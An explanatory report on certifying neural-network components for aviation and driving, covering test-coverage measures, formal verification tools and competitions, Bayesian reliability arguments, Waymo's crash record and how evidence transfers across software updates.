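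Durand and colleagues consider interpretability useful for debugging but would leave it out of the certification argument. They want to certify a network by its measured performance, much as engineers qualify hardware, which avoids having to explain every new design. But performance tests cannot expose a shortcut that works on the test images as well as the training images. If every wolf in both sets stands in snow, for example, a network that detects snow instead of wolves can pass until somebody thinks to photograph a wolf on grass. An explanation of how the network works might reveal the shortcut sooner.

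### A measure tied to faults

Engineers need a measure of test adequacy that tracks the faults learned functions actually have. For a test set T with a coverage score C(T), it would support a statement of this kind:

if C(T) ≥ c, then P(T reveals no failure, given a network with a serious fault) ≤ α

Here c is the score that testers must reach, and α is the highest chance the authority will accept of missing a serious fault. Kim and colleagues also say that the score should never fall when testers add a test, should not depend on test order, and should have a known maximum.

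No measure in use comes with evidence for such a statement. To get it, researchers could train many copies of the camera network with deliberate mistakes, such as leaving out all the snow images or mislabelling some gliders. They could then check whether higher-scoring test sets expose more of the faulty copies than lower-scoring sets of the same size. Kim and colleagues made a small start with 101 deliberately flawed networks. The original test set exposed 44 of them, and a version with slight adversarial changes exposed 46, although NLC's inventors had assumed that such a version would be weaker.

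The planted mistakes would have to resemble the ones developers make. Kim and colleagues report that there is still no comprehensive benchmark of real faults in neural networks.

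## Proving properties of learned components

A test shows what a network does with one input. A proof can cover every input in a region at once, including those nobody will ever try, so it needs no measure of how good the tests are. The statement to prove has the form

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

Here f is the trained network, X is a set of inputs and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. A verifier is a program that tries to prove the statement. It may succeed, find a counterexample (an input in X whose output lies outside Y) or run out of time. It works directly on the weights, so engineers do not need to know what any single weight is for.

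### Bounding a two-neuron network by hand

The tiny network that compared the brightness of an object, x₁, with that of its background, x₂, is small enough to verify on paper. Suppose its developers have corrected the faulty weight from 0.2 to 1:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

The program still reports an aircraft if y is at least 0.3. Let X contain every input in which both brightness values lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The two values then differ by at most 0.2, so the program should report nothing. Y therefore contains all outputs below 0.3.

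Interval bound propagation carries the ranges through the network one operation at a time. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and so does x₂ − x₁. Both h₁ and h₂ therefore lie between 0 and 0.2, and their sum lies between 0 and 0.4. Since 0.4 is above the threshold, the method fails to prove the property, even though the property is true.

The bound is too loose because the method adds the largest h₁ to the largest h₂, although no input makes both units positive. In a deep network, such errors can grow from layer to layer.

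Splitting the problem into two cases removes the error. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is zero and y equals h₁, which is at most 0.2. If x₁ is less than x₂, then h₁ is zero and y equals h₂, which is also at most 0.2. The output stays below 0.3 in both cases, which completes the proof.

The same arithmetic reveals the original fault. With the weight still at 0.2, if objects are no brighter than 0.3 and backgrounds are at least 0.7, then h₁ is zero, h₂ lies between 0.4 and 1, and y lies between 0.08 and 0.2. The network therefore misses all of these dark aircraft, a fault that two tests with full coverage did not reveal. However, finding it this way required someone to think of checking dark objects first.

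### Why the exact problem is hard

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes max(0, z). Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Verifiers avoid checking most of these combinations by first computing bounds on each z, which often show that a unit is always on or always off throughout X.

No known method avoids the explosion for every network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it among a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. Turning a logic puzzle into a network is one way to see why. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that does this.

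The puzzle asks whether some choice of true (1) and false (0) for a list of variables satisfies a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c". In a simplified version, each clause becomes one ReLU:

max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c))

This equals 1 if the choice violates the clause and 0 otherwise. Further units add a penalty for any input strictly between 0 and 1. If the network outputs the total, its output is always above zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution.

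This result is about the worst case. Four of the tools solved all 100 of the competition's puzzles, which had up to 100 variables.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Researchers first proved useful properties of a realistic safety-critical network in work on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns that certified avionics might not have enough memory for it. As an experiment, they replaced an early version of the table with 45 networks that together need less than 3 MB.

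Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for the advisories "clear of conflict", weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues built their verifier, Reluplex, on the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities. Reluplex lets a ReLU temporarily have an impossible value, then repairs it, and splits it into two cases only after five repairs. After it had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds often showed which case applied to each of the others. On eight simple test problems with a four-hour limit, the best general-purpose solver solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

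The researchers then tried ten properties of the advice itself, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts | 110 hours for the proofs |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
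| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | 84 proofs | 11 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proof | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – |

The 35 counterexamples arose because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable. The verifier had correctly found violations of the written property, but the property was stricter than necessary.

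Ten properties also leave most of the behaviour unverified. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) points out that verifiers have proved selected properties of such networks but not that they fully agree with the original table, which is why some designs add a "safety net" of stored corrections.

### What verifiers can handle now

In the 2026 competition, the ACAS Xu networks were among the easier problems. Three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, under a limit of 116 seconds each. Many of the proofs took the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, about two seconds. Its results on a selection of problems show how far the field has moved beyond networks of this size:

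| Network | Parameters | Property | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Limits on the advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power-grid planner | 4,000 to 680,000 | Plan roughly respects the grid's physical limits | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label survives small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
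| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The transformers, a type of network with more complicated arithmetic, have under 80,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 problems unresolved. The designers of those problems had removed the easy ones. It is more worrying that no tool proved any property of the traffic-sign classifiers, the best of which recognises 96% of German signs in ordinary tests.

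Verifiers are programs too, and can give wrong answers. NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, on problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made no such errors. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

An aviation authority would want evidence about any tool whose results replace tests. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each verifier to output a full proof that a separate program could check, so that engineers would have to trust only the checker.

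### What a proof about a camera covers

The ACAS Xu properties can be stated because the inputs are physical quantities. "Near and approaching from the left" is a range of distances and angles, and anyone who understands flying can judge whether "strong right" is the correct response. The camera function's inputs, however, are pixels, and nobody can write down the set of pixel values that show an aircraft.

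Researchers therefore usually prove robustness to small changes. They take an image x₀ whose correct label is known and show that

if every pixel of x is within ε of the same pixel in x₀, then f(x) has the same label as x₀

With 256 shades per pixel, ε = 1/255 allows each pixel to become one shade lighter or darker. For a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, one proof covers about 10⁴⁷⁷¹ images, far more than anyone could test. But if the aircraft moves sideways by one pixel, the pixels along its edges usually change by much more than one shade, and the proof no longer applies.

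One set of 100 competition problems concerns a camera that moves. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of them and proved that the property held in 93. But the movements are tiny, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees, and an aeroplane's vibration would move a camera further.

To get robustness guarantees for a wider tolerance, an engineer would have to accept many more wrong answers on ordinary images. Konstantin Kaulen trained several image classifiers to make their robustness easier to prove. With a tolerance of 2/255, one of them labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the correct label was robust for 66.0%. With a tolerance of 8/255, a network of the same design labelled 57.2% correctly, and the proportion proved robust was 35.5%.

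What the camera function needs is a statement about scenes:

for every scene s that contains an aircraft within range, f(c(s)) is close to the aircraft's true position

Here c stands for everything that turns a scene into an image, including light, haze, lens and sensor. Nobody has a formula for c, so the usual substitute is a generator G(s, z), a second network trained to generate an image from a few physical quantities s and a few extra numbers z that represent variations such as lighting.

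Researchers have tried this with a controller that uses camera images to keep an aircraft on a taxiway. They joined a generator to the controller and verified the combination as a single network. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two extra numbers between −0.8 and 0.8. Nine of the competition's tools settled all 60 problems about this network. Each problem was to determine whether the steering command stayed close to the value given by a simple formula.

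These proofs cover only images that the generator can draw. They would extend to the real camera if engineers could also show that

for every scene s, some permitted z makes G(s, z) differ from c(s) by at most ε per pixel

and that the controller tolerates differences of that size. A verifier can help with the tolerance. The inequality itself is a claim about the world, on the far side of Harper's distinction between descriptions and behaviour, and engineers have no established way to confirm it for every scene.

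### Following the system through time

A correct output at one moment does not make a flight safe. A closed-loop proof follows the network and the vehicle together:

ẋ = g(x, N(x))

The network chooses an action based on the vehicle's state, and a model describes how the vehicle then moves. The verifier starts with a set of possible states, bounds the network's actions, calculates a set containing every state the vehicle could reach a moment later, and repeats. If none of these sets touches a hazard, the vehicle is safe for the period covered. Any overestimate in one step enlarges the set used in the next, so long periods are difficult to verify.

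The alternative is to find a set of safe states that the vehicle can never leave, as with Rueß and Burton's emergency brake. In one group of competition problems, a second network defines the proposed set, and the verifier checks the whole range of states for any that would let the system leave it. The best tools settled all 12 problems, six of them with counterexamples. In another group, α,β-CROWN confirmed the Lyapunov stability of a small drone's controller in 68 cases and found counterexamples in 12. The designers of these problems had made them manageable by replacing the drone's equations of motion with a neural network that approximates them, so the proofs apply to the approximation.

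Assumptions about the surroundings can be just as restrictive. Researchers have proved closed-loop avoidance properties for simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS Xu. In the version that gives turn advice, both aircraft fly at a fixed 200 feet per second, according to Christensen and colleagues. Real aircraft change speed, and a pilot may ignore the advice.

Sensors cause a different problem, because in the equation the network receives the true state, not a measurement of it. Closed-loop proofs can allow for small measurement errors. The braking car needed 75 m to stop from 30 m/s on a dry road. If its measured distance is never wrong by more than 5 m, it can brake at a measured 80 m and still stop in time. But if the vision system misses the lorry, the car has no measured distance at all, and no margin is large enough. The proof therefore depends on a limit to perception errors, and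 nobody can yet prove such a limit for the vision system.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Reluplex co-creator Clark Barrett, proposed making this kind of proof a general requirement for AI systems that could do great harm. They ask for a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier must then produce a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. If the world model contains probabilities, the certificate gives an upper limit on the chance of harm.

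Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million behind a similar plan, the Safeguarded AI programme, with Dalrymple as its programme director.

Critics doubt that anyone can supply the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols and that nobody can model a human body or a society in enough detail to prove that an action will do no harm. Even with a perfect model, somebody would still have to measure the present state of the world accurately enough to use the model.

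The objection is strongest for general-purpose AI, which may affect almost anything, and weaker where engineers already trust a theory. Electrical engineers largely agree on the world model and specification for the competition's power-grid planner, because known equations govern the flow of current and every transmission line has a limit. Even so, the designers of those problems admit that the changes in demand they consider do not exactly match physical laws. A world model for the camera function would need an error limit as well supported as those of the flight models behind certified autopilots.

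### Machine-written proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, even a good specification was of limited use, because experts needed years to prove that a large program met it. AI has now removed much of that work for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs in a project with Theorem, a formal methods firm.

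The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs programs on random inputs to make them crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted the project's tests into formal specifications. Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof for Rocq, a program that checks each logical step. In the process, it found and fixed hundreds of errors that random testing had missed.

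EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that a program started at any of 239 points with an input smaller than 64 MB finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply to compiled code for RISC-V, a family of processors, and rely on a mathematical model of the processor and the Linux operating system. The security firm Zellic has since published a similar proof for a complete program on x86, the more complicated processor design used in most desktop computers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes this proof as the start of a reusable method.

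The project could grow so large because one specification, "does not crash", fits every program. Theorem's *lf-lean* generalises this idea to some classes of task, where people define once how to generate specifications and the human effort stays the same however many programs there are. But a program that never crashes can still be useless. For example, an altitude limiter that always outputs zero would meet the "does not crash" specification, but it could fly an aeroplane into the ground.

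Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, conforms to the public specification of its data format. This much stronger result was possible because people had already written down exactly what the program should do.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that specifications and models are now the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but their examples are persuasive. When researchers asked Claude to model a particular database program, it produced essentially a textbook description of the program's underlying method. The description passed every formal check but had little to do with the actual code. In another case, an AI tool had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The tool declared x to be a whole number.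 Since no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, the false claim became provable.

A proof checker would accept both results, because it checks only that the conclusion follows from the definitions. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. The checker's software accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% meant the same as the originals.

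Machine-written proofs could soon show that the camera function's code carries out the network's multiplications and additions correctly and never crashes. An AI system could also propose a formal definition of "an image that contains an aircraft", perhaps in minutes. For now, engineers would have to check that definition against labelled images, the same kind of evidence they already use to test the network.

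## Operating experience as evidence, and what happens when the system changes

Tests and proofs cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. A system in service also encounters situations nobody listed, so its operating record is evidence about how it handles them. Before relying on that record, an authority would have to know how long it must be and whether it still applies after the next software update.

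### How long a clean record must be

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of p per hour, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is

P(no failure in n hours) = e^(−pn)

To support the claim that the rate is below p, testers run the system for so long that one with a rate of p would probably have failed by then. At confidence 1 − α, they need

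e^(−pn) ≤ α, so n ≥ ln(1/α)/p

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3. Demonstrating aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is based on accident rates in the 1960s, therefore requires about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. A whole fleet would not fly that many hours either. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) put the chance of one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years at about 0.1. This implies roughly 100 million flight hours, a thirtieth of the number required.

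*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same arithmetic to cars. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. If one fatal crash occurred along the way, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate their cars' safety by test-driving them before release.

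Less serious harm is much easier to measure because it is more common. RAND, the research organisation where Kalra and Paddock worked, reported 78 injuries per 100 million miles for 2015. At that rate, the same test for injuries needs less than 4 million miles.

### Looking for a shorter route

Testing many copies of a system at once saves time, but not enough to make testing practical when the required failure rate is very low. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Butler and Finelli thought that testers of such expensive systems could rarely afford more than ten copies.

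Developers can also try to predict reliability from how it improves as they remove bugs. In one experiment, the share of inputs on which a program failed fell from 98% to 0.08% over six successive versions. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the same target. The last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear, even if the trend continued perfectly.

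Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold while total testing time rose almost 12-fold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

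Redundancy can reduce failures, but it helps less when the same inputs are difficult for both systems. If two teams write separate programs, each fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail together on one in a million. Suppose instead that 1% of inputs are difficult and each program fails on a tenth of those, and on nothing else. Each still fails on one input in 1,000, but both fail together on one in 10,000, a hundred times more often. For two camera networks, low sun would be an obvious difficult input. Littlewood and Strigini report that experiments with separately written programs found a real improvement, though much less than independence would imply.

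Testing can demonstrate very low failure rates for systems that act rarely. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing to Butler and Finelli's target takes 1.3 years. Flight controls, however, process at least ten inputs a second, and a camera function has to process a stream of images.

Computers have become much faster since 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), reviewing their own argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very long simulated tests are now feasible. Doubts about the simulator and the test oracle then matter more than the number of test hours. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that other writers had attributed to them. How much testers can show depends on the system, the evidence they can collect about it and the money they have.

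### Conservative Bayesian inference

The figure of 3 billion hours does not account for what engineers know about a system before the test starts. Bayesian statistics lets them include that knowledge. An assessor begins with a prior, a distribution of belief over the possible failure rates, and updates it as evidence comes in. According to Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor who starts with no opinion and sees t₀ hours of failure-free operation should give even odds that the system will run for another t₀ hours without failing. That assessor would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds on another billion.

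Assessors usually have an opinion about a system's failure rate, but it is rarely precise enough to define a whole prior distribution. If they choose a distribution for mathematical convenience, they may add optimism that they cannot justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of belief. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives the example of an assessor who is 80% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻³. The method considers every prior that fits such a statement and uses the one that leads to the lowest final confidence.

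Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a system's failure rate is at most ε = 10⁻⁵ per hour, and wants 95% confidence that it is at most p = 10⁻⁴. In the worst prior that fits, the 80% sits exactly at ε, the highest rate it allows. The other 20% sits just above p, where a bad system has the best chance of surviving the test. After n hours without a failure, the confidence is

0.8e^(−εn) / (0.8e^(−εn) + 0.2e^(−pn))

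This reaches 95% after about 17,300 hours, whereas the calculation without prior evidence requires 30,000. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the two percentages mean different things. The Bayesian figure is the probability that the failure rate is below the limit, while the classical one means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing.

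The saving is useful for modest targets, but it's too small to make testing to 10⁻⁹ practical. If the assessor is 80% confident of a rate of at most 10⁻¹⁰ and wants 95% confidence of 10⁻⁹, the test still takes 1.7 billion hours. A million hours would raise the confidence from 80% to 80.01%.

Early versions of the method were for systems such as nuclear protection software, where any failure matters and the test must have none. Later work allows for failures because driverless cars do crash, but a failure can greatly weaken the argument. If the system in the example failed once in its 17,300 hours, the worst prior would put the 80% prior probability at a failure rate of zero, where a failure is impossible, and the confidence would fall to zero. The assessor can avoid this by arguing that no real system has a failure rate below, say, 10⁻⁶. Even then, the confidence would be only about 18%.

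All this assumes that each hour is an independent test. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop that assumption by adding a second unknown, the probability that a run fails if the previous run failed. This fits the camera function, whose misses tend to cluster in successive images. Ten thousand images from one flight are therefore much weaker evidence than ten thousand from different flights.

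Assessors also need evidence to support the 80%. For conventional software, they can cite a disciplined process and long experience with similar products, although Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody has collected good statistics on how well such processes work. For a learned component, they have less experience to cite.

### 271 million driverless miles

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the largest published record of driverless operation. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Kalra and Paddock were right that no developer would drive that far before release. Waymo covered the distance after release, with members of the public in the cars and on the streets around them.

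| Outcome of crash | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo counts its crashes from the reports that federal rules require, regardless of fault. It takes human crash rates from police records in the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Because about a third of injury crashes go unreported, it raises the human injury rate to compensate. It cannot adjust for the time of day, since nobody publishes human mileage by the hour.

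The company has an interest in the result, but researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of crashes up to the end of 2024 and asked, for each one, whether a reasonable person would have called the police. In about 50 million driverless miles, 64 Waymo crashes met this test. The rate was 68% below that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

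The size of the benefit depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. The estimates also cover different years and areas. Teoh and colleagues include Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo concentrates on the dense districts its cars serve. Waymo's injury-crash rate there is 90% lower than that of human drivers on its own figures and 76% lower on theirs.

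Teoh and colleagues add that beating an average that includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers does not make a deployment "safe". Waymo replies that it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures, since nobody was in the Waymo vehicle in nearly half of the 64 crashes. This can't explain the whole difference, because airbag deployments fell by as much as injuries did and don't depend on whether the car is occupied.

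The result also can't be extended to other companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The researchers also counted 50 Cruise crashes and 10 Zoox crashes that people would probably have reported, but they couldn't calculate crash rates without the mileage.

The record shows conclusively that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes involving injuries or airbag deployments than average drivers would on these cities' surface streets. The evidence is also strong for serious injuries. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with serious injury or death, when human drivers would have had about 58. Chance could plausibly explain this gap only if the benchmark were more than six times too high. The count of three may rise a little because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it obtains the police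 report.

Fatal crashes are rare, so comparing their rates takes more driving. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, so about one would be expected in Waymo's first 50 million. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result. Over 271 million miles, about six would be expected, and Waymo would need to have had no more than one to show a difference from human drivers at the usual 95% level. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to judge fatalities separately.

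The record falls even further short of aviation's target. If the cars averaged 20 mph, they have driven for about 14 million hours. If a kind of accident has never happened in that time, the record supports a claim that its rate is below about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That bound is 200 times aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

### When the system or its use changes

The formula for n treats p as a constant, but Waymo's record combines every software release since the service began. Waymo explains that splitting the miles by release would leave too few per release for firm conclusions, and that recent miles make up most of the total. Both points are true, but neither helps anyone judge the latest release. Suppose an update made serious crashes ten times as frequent. Over the next 10 million miles, the cars would have about one such crash. The combined record would go from three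 in 271 million miles to four in 281 million, a rate still 93% below the human benchmark.

A change of surroundings can alter p even if the software stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and that nobody knows how to convert the figure for one environment into the figure for another. None of Waymo's five cities has much snow, and the company's comparison leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) similarly caution that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance.

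Updates to conventional aircraft equipment are fairly rare, but a carmaker can send new software over the air to every vehicle in a fleet overnight. A mistake can therefore reach all of them before any has driven a mile with it, though the company can correct a fault just as quickly. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing cannot establish the failure rates avionics requires, but questions whether software needs to meet them. If engineers remove each fault from every copy after its first failure, the number of faults limits the total number of accidents. However, each repair creates another new version, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can make a system worse by any amount.

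A system that the FAA calls "learned" accumulates operating experience between updates, but one it calls "learning" may change too often to accumulate enough. If each car also learned from its own journeys, no two would be alike and nobody could simply add their miles together. Delseny and colleagues limited their analysis to systems that finish learning before they enter service.

Regulators have begun to deal with planned change. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, such as retraining an image-reading program for a new scanner, describes how it will retrain and test each version, and assesses the risks. It can then release updates without applying again, as long as they follow the plan.

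This means the regulator makes its judgement earlier, but the new version still has to pass the tests in the plan. Repeated attempts can make those tests easier to pass by luck. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the manufacturer tries 20 such versions on fresh samples, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The plan therefore has to limit or account for failed attempts.

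The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, due to apply from January 2027, is more restrictive. It requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It also forbids changes to a machine's settings or rules, including changes the machine makes while learning, if they could create a hazard. Manufacturers must therefore limit what the machine may learn. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a network that the manufacturer trained and then froze.

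### How much of the old record carries over

The strictest policy is to start again with every version. In Levy and Perl's proposal, the developer tests the new version against the same failure limit and set of conditions, and the result either confirms or invalidates the certificate. This works when the test is a quick calculation, but mileage takes too long to accumulate again for each version. Waymo's fleet drove about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace it would need about 16 months with unchanged software to cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

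Counting all the old miles in full has the opposite fault, since it can hide a tenfold deterioration. A compromise would be to count each old mile as a fraction w of a new one:

w × old miles + new miles ≥ ln(1/α)/p

With 250 million clean old miles, the fleet would need another 150 million to reach 275 million if w = 0.5, but only 50 million if w = 0.9. The result depends on w, and Littlewood and Strigini found in 1993 that there was no convincing measure of how similar two software products are.

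It is more honest to state the doubt about the update directly. Let C be the confidence that the old version met the target, and q the confidence that the new version is no worse. Whatever the relation between these two beliefs, the confidence that the new version meets the target is at least

C + q − 1

The assessor can use this as the starting point for conservative Bayesian inference and raise it as new miles accumulate. Suppose C is 0.95 and the developer's last 20 updates all left the system no worse. After n successes in n attempts, a standard formula that Littlewood and Strigini apply to development methods puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). With 20 successes, q is 21/22, or about 0.95, so the guaranteed confidence falls to about 0.90. After three updates in quick succession with the same q, it falls to 0.81. Even this calculation is optimistic, because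 the developer would have needed a very long record for each of the 20 versions to know that none was worse.

For the altitude limiter, q can come from the code. Engineers trace which lines changed and which requirements those lines serve, and show that the rest is untouched. Retraining a network can alter any of its weights, so they would have to compare behaviour instead. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree:

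new error rate ≤ old error rate + rate of disagreement

Engineers can run both versions of the camera function on the same recorded flights and measure how often they disagree, without knowing any right answers. If the versions disagree on 1,000 images out of a million, people need to label only those 1,000 to find out where the new version is worse. This seems the most promising basis for a transfer rule, but the recordings must represent future flights, and a million images are too few to reveal a new error that occurs once in a billion.

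The comparison is also harder when the system's actions affect what happens next. If a new planner brakes earlier than the old one did, the car behind would have reacted differently, so the recording no longer shows what would have happened. A simulator can fill in the reaction, but this requires evidence that its model of other drivers is accurate.

An authority therefore lacks a justified rule that takes a description of the change, in the software or in its use, and gives a limit on how much the failure rate could have risen:

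P(new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + δ) ≥ q

Engineers have reasonable grounds for choosing δ and q when the change is a small edit to traceable code. They have no established way to choose them for a retrained network at the failure rates aviation requires, other than by collecting the operating hours again.

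## Predicting performance on inputs never tested

Engineers can compare two versions of the camera function on recorded flights, but they can use the result to predict performance on future flights only if they can connect the images they tested to those they didn't. The written rule and the traced code provide that connection for the altitude limiter. A learned component needs a theory of generalisation, which relates performance on known examples to performance on everything else.

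EASA asks applicants for a piece of such a theory. Objective LM-04 in EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024, is that the applicant "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". Under LM-14, the applicant then checks those bounds on the test set. A bound limits the gap between the error rate in development, E_in, and the error rate in operation, E_out:

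P(|E_out − E_in| < ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the margin, and δ is the chance that an unlucky draw of data makes the statement false. The objective is a preview of future rules and is not yet binding.

### Counting errors on a held-out test set

The simplest bound comes from running the finished network on n images that its developers kept back. If the images are independent draws from operating conditions, Hoeffding's inequality gives

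P(|E_test − E_out| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For a margin of 0.001 at 99.9% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.001, so

n ≥ ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.001²) ≈ 3.8 million

The formula does not include the network's size, so the bound works for any model. But a margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many images, or 380 million.

Hoeffding's inequality gives an unnecessarily high bound when errors are rare, because it must also hold for an error rate of 50%, where results vary most by chance. If the network makes no errors on the 3.8 million images, the formula for a clean operating record gives an upper bound on its error rate of about 1.8 in a million at the same confidence. At ten images a second, that still allows about one error every 15 hours.

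To estimate the rate of errors too rare to appear in the sample, testers have to assume something about the shape of the distribution. Levy and Perl's tool assumes that the network's highest score for a wrong answer follows a bell curve, after a transformation if necessary. They acknowledge that this does not hold for every kind of input. The assumption matters most in the far tail of the curve, where there are no data to check it.

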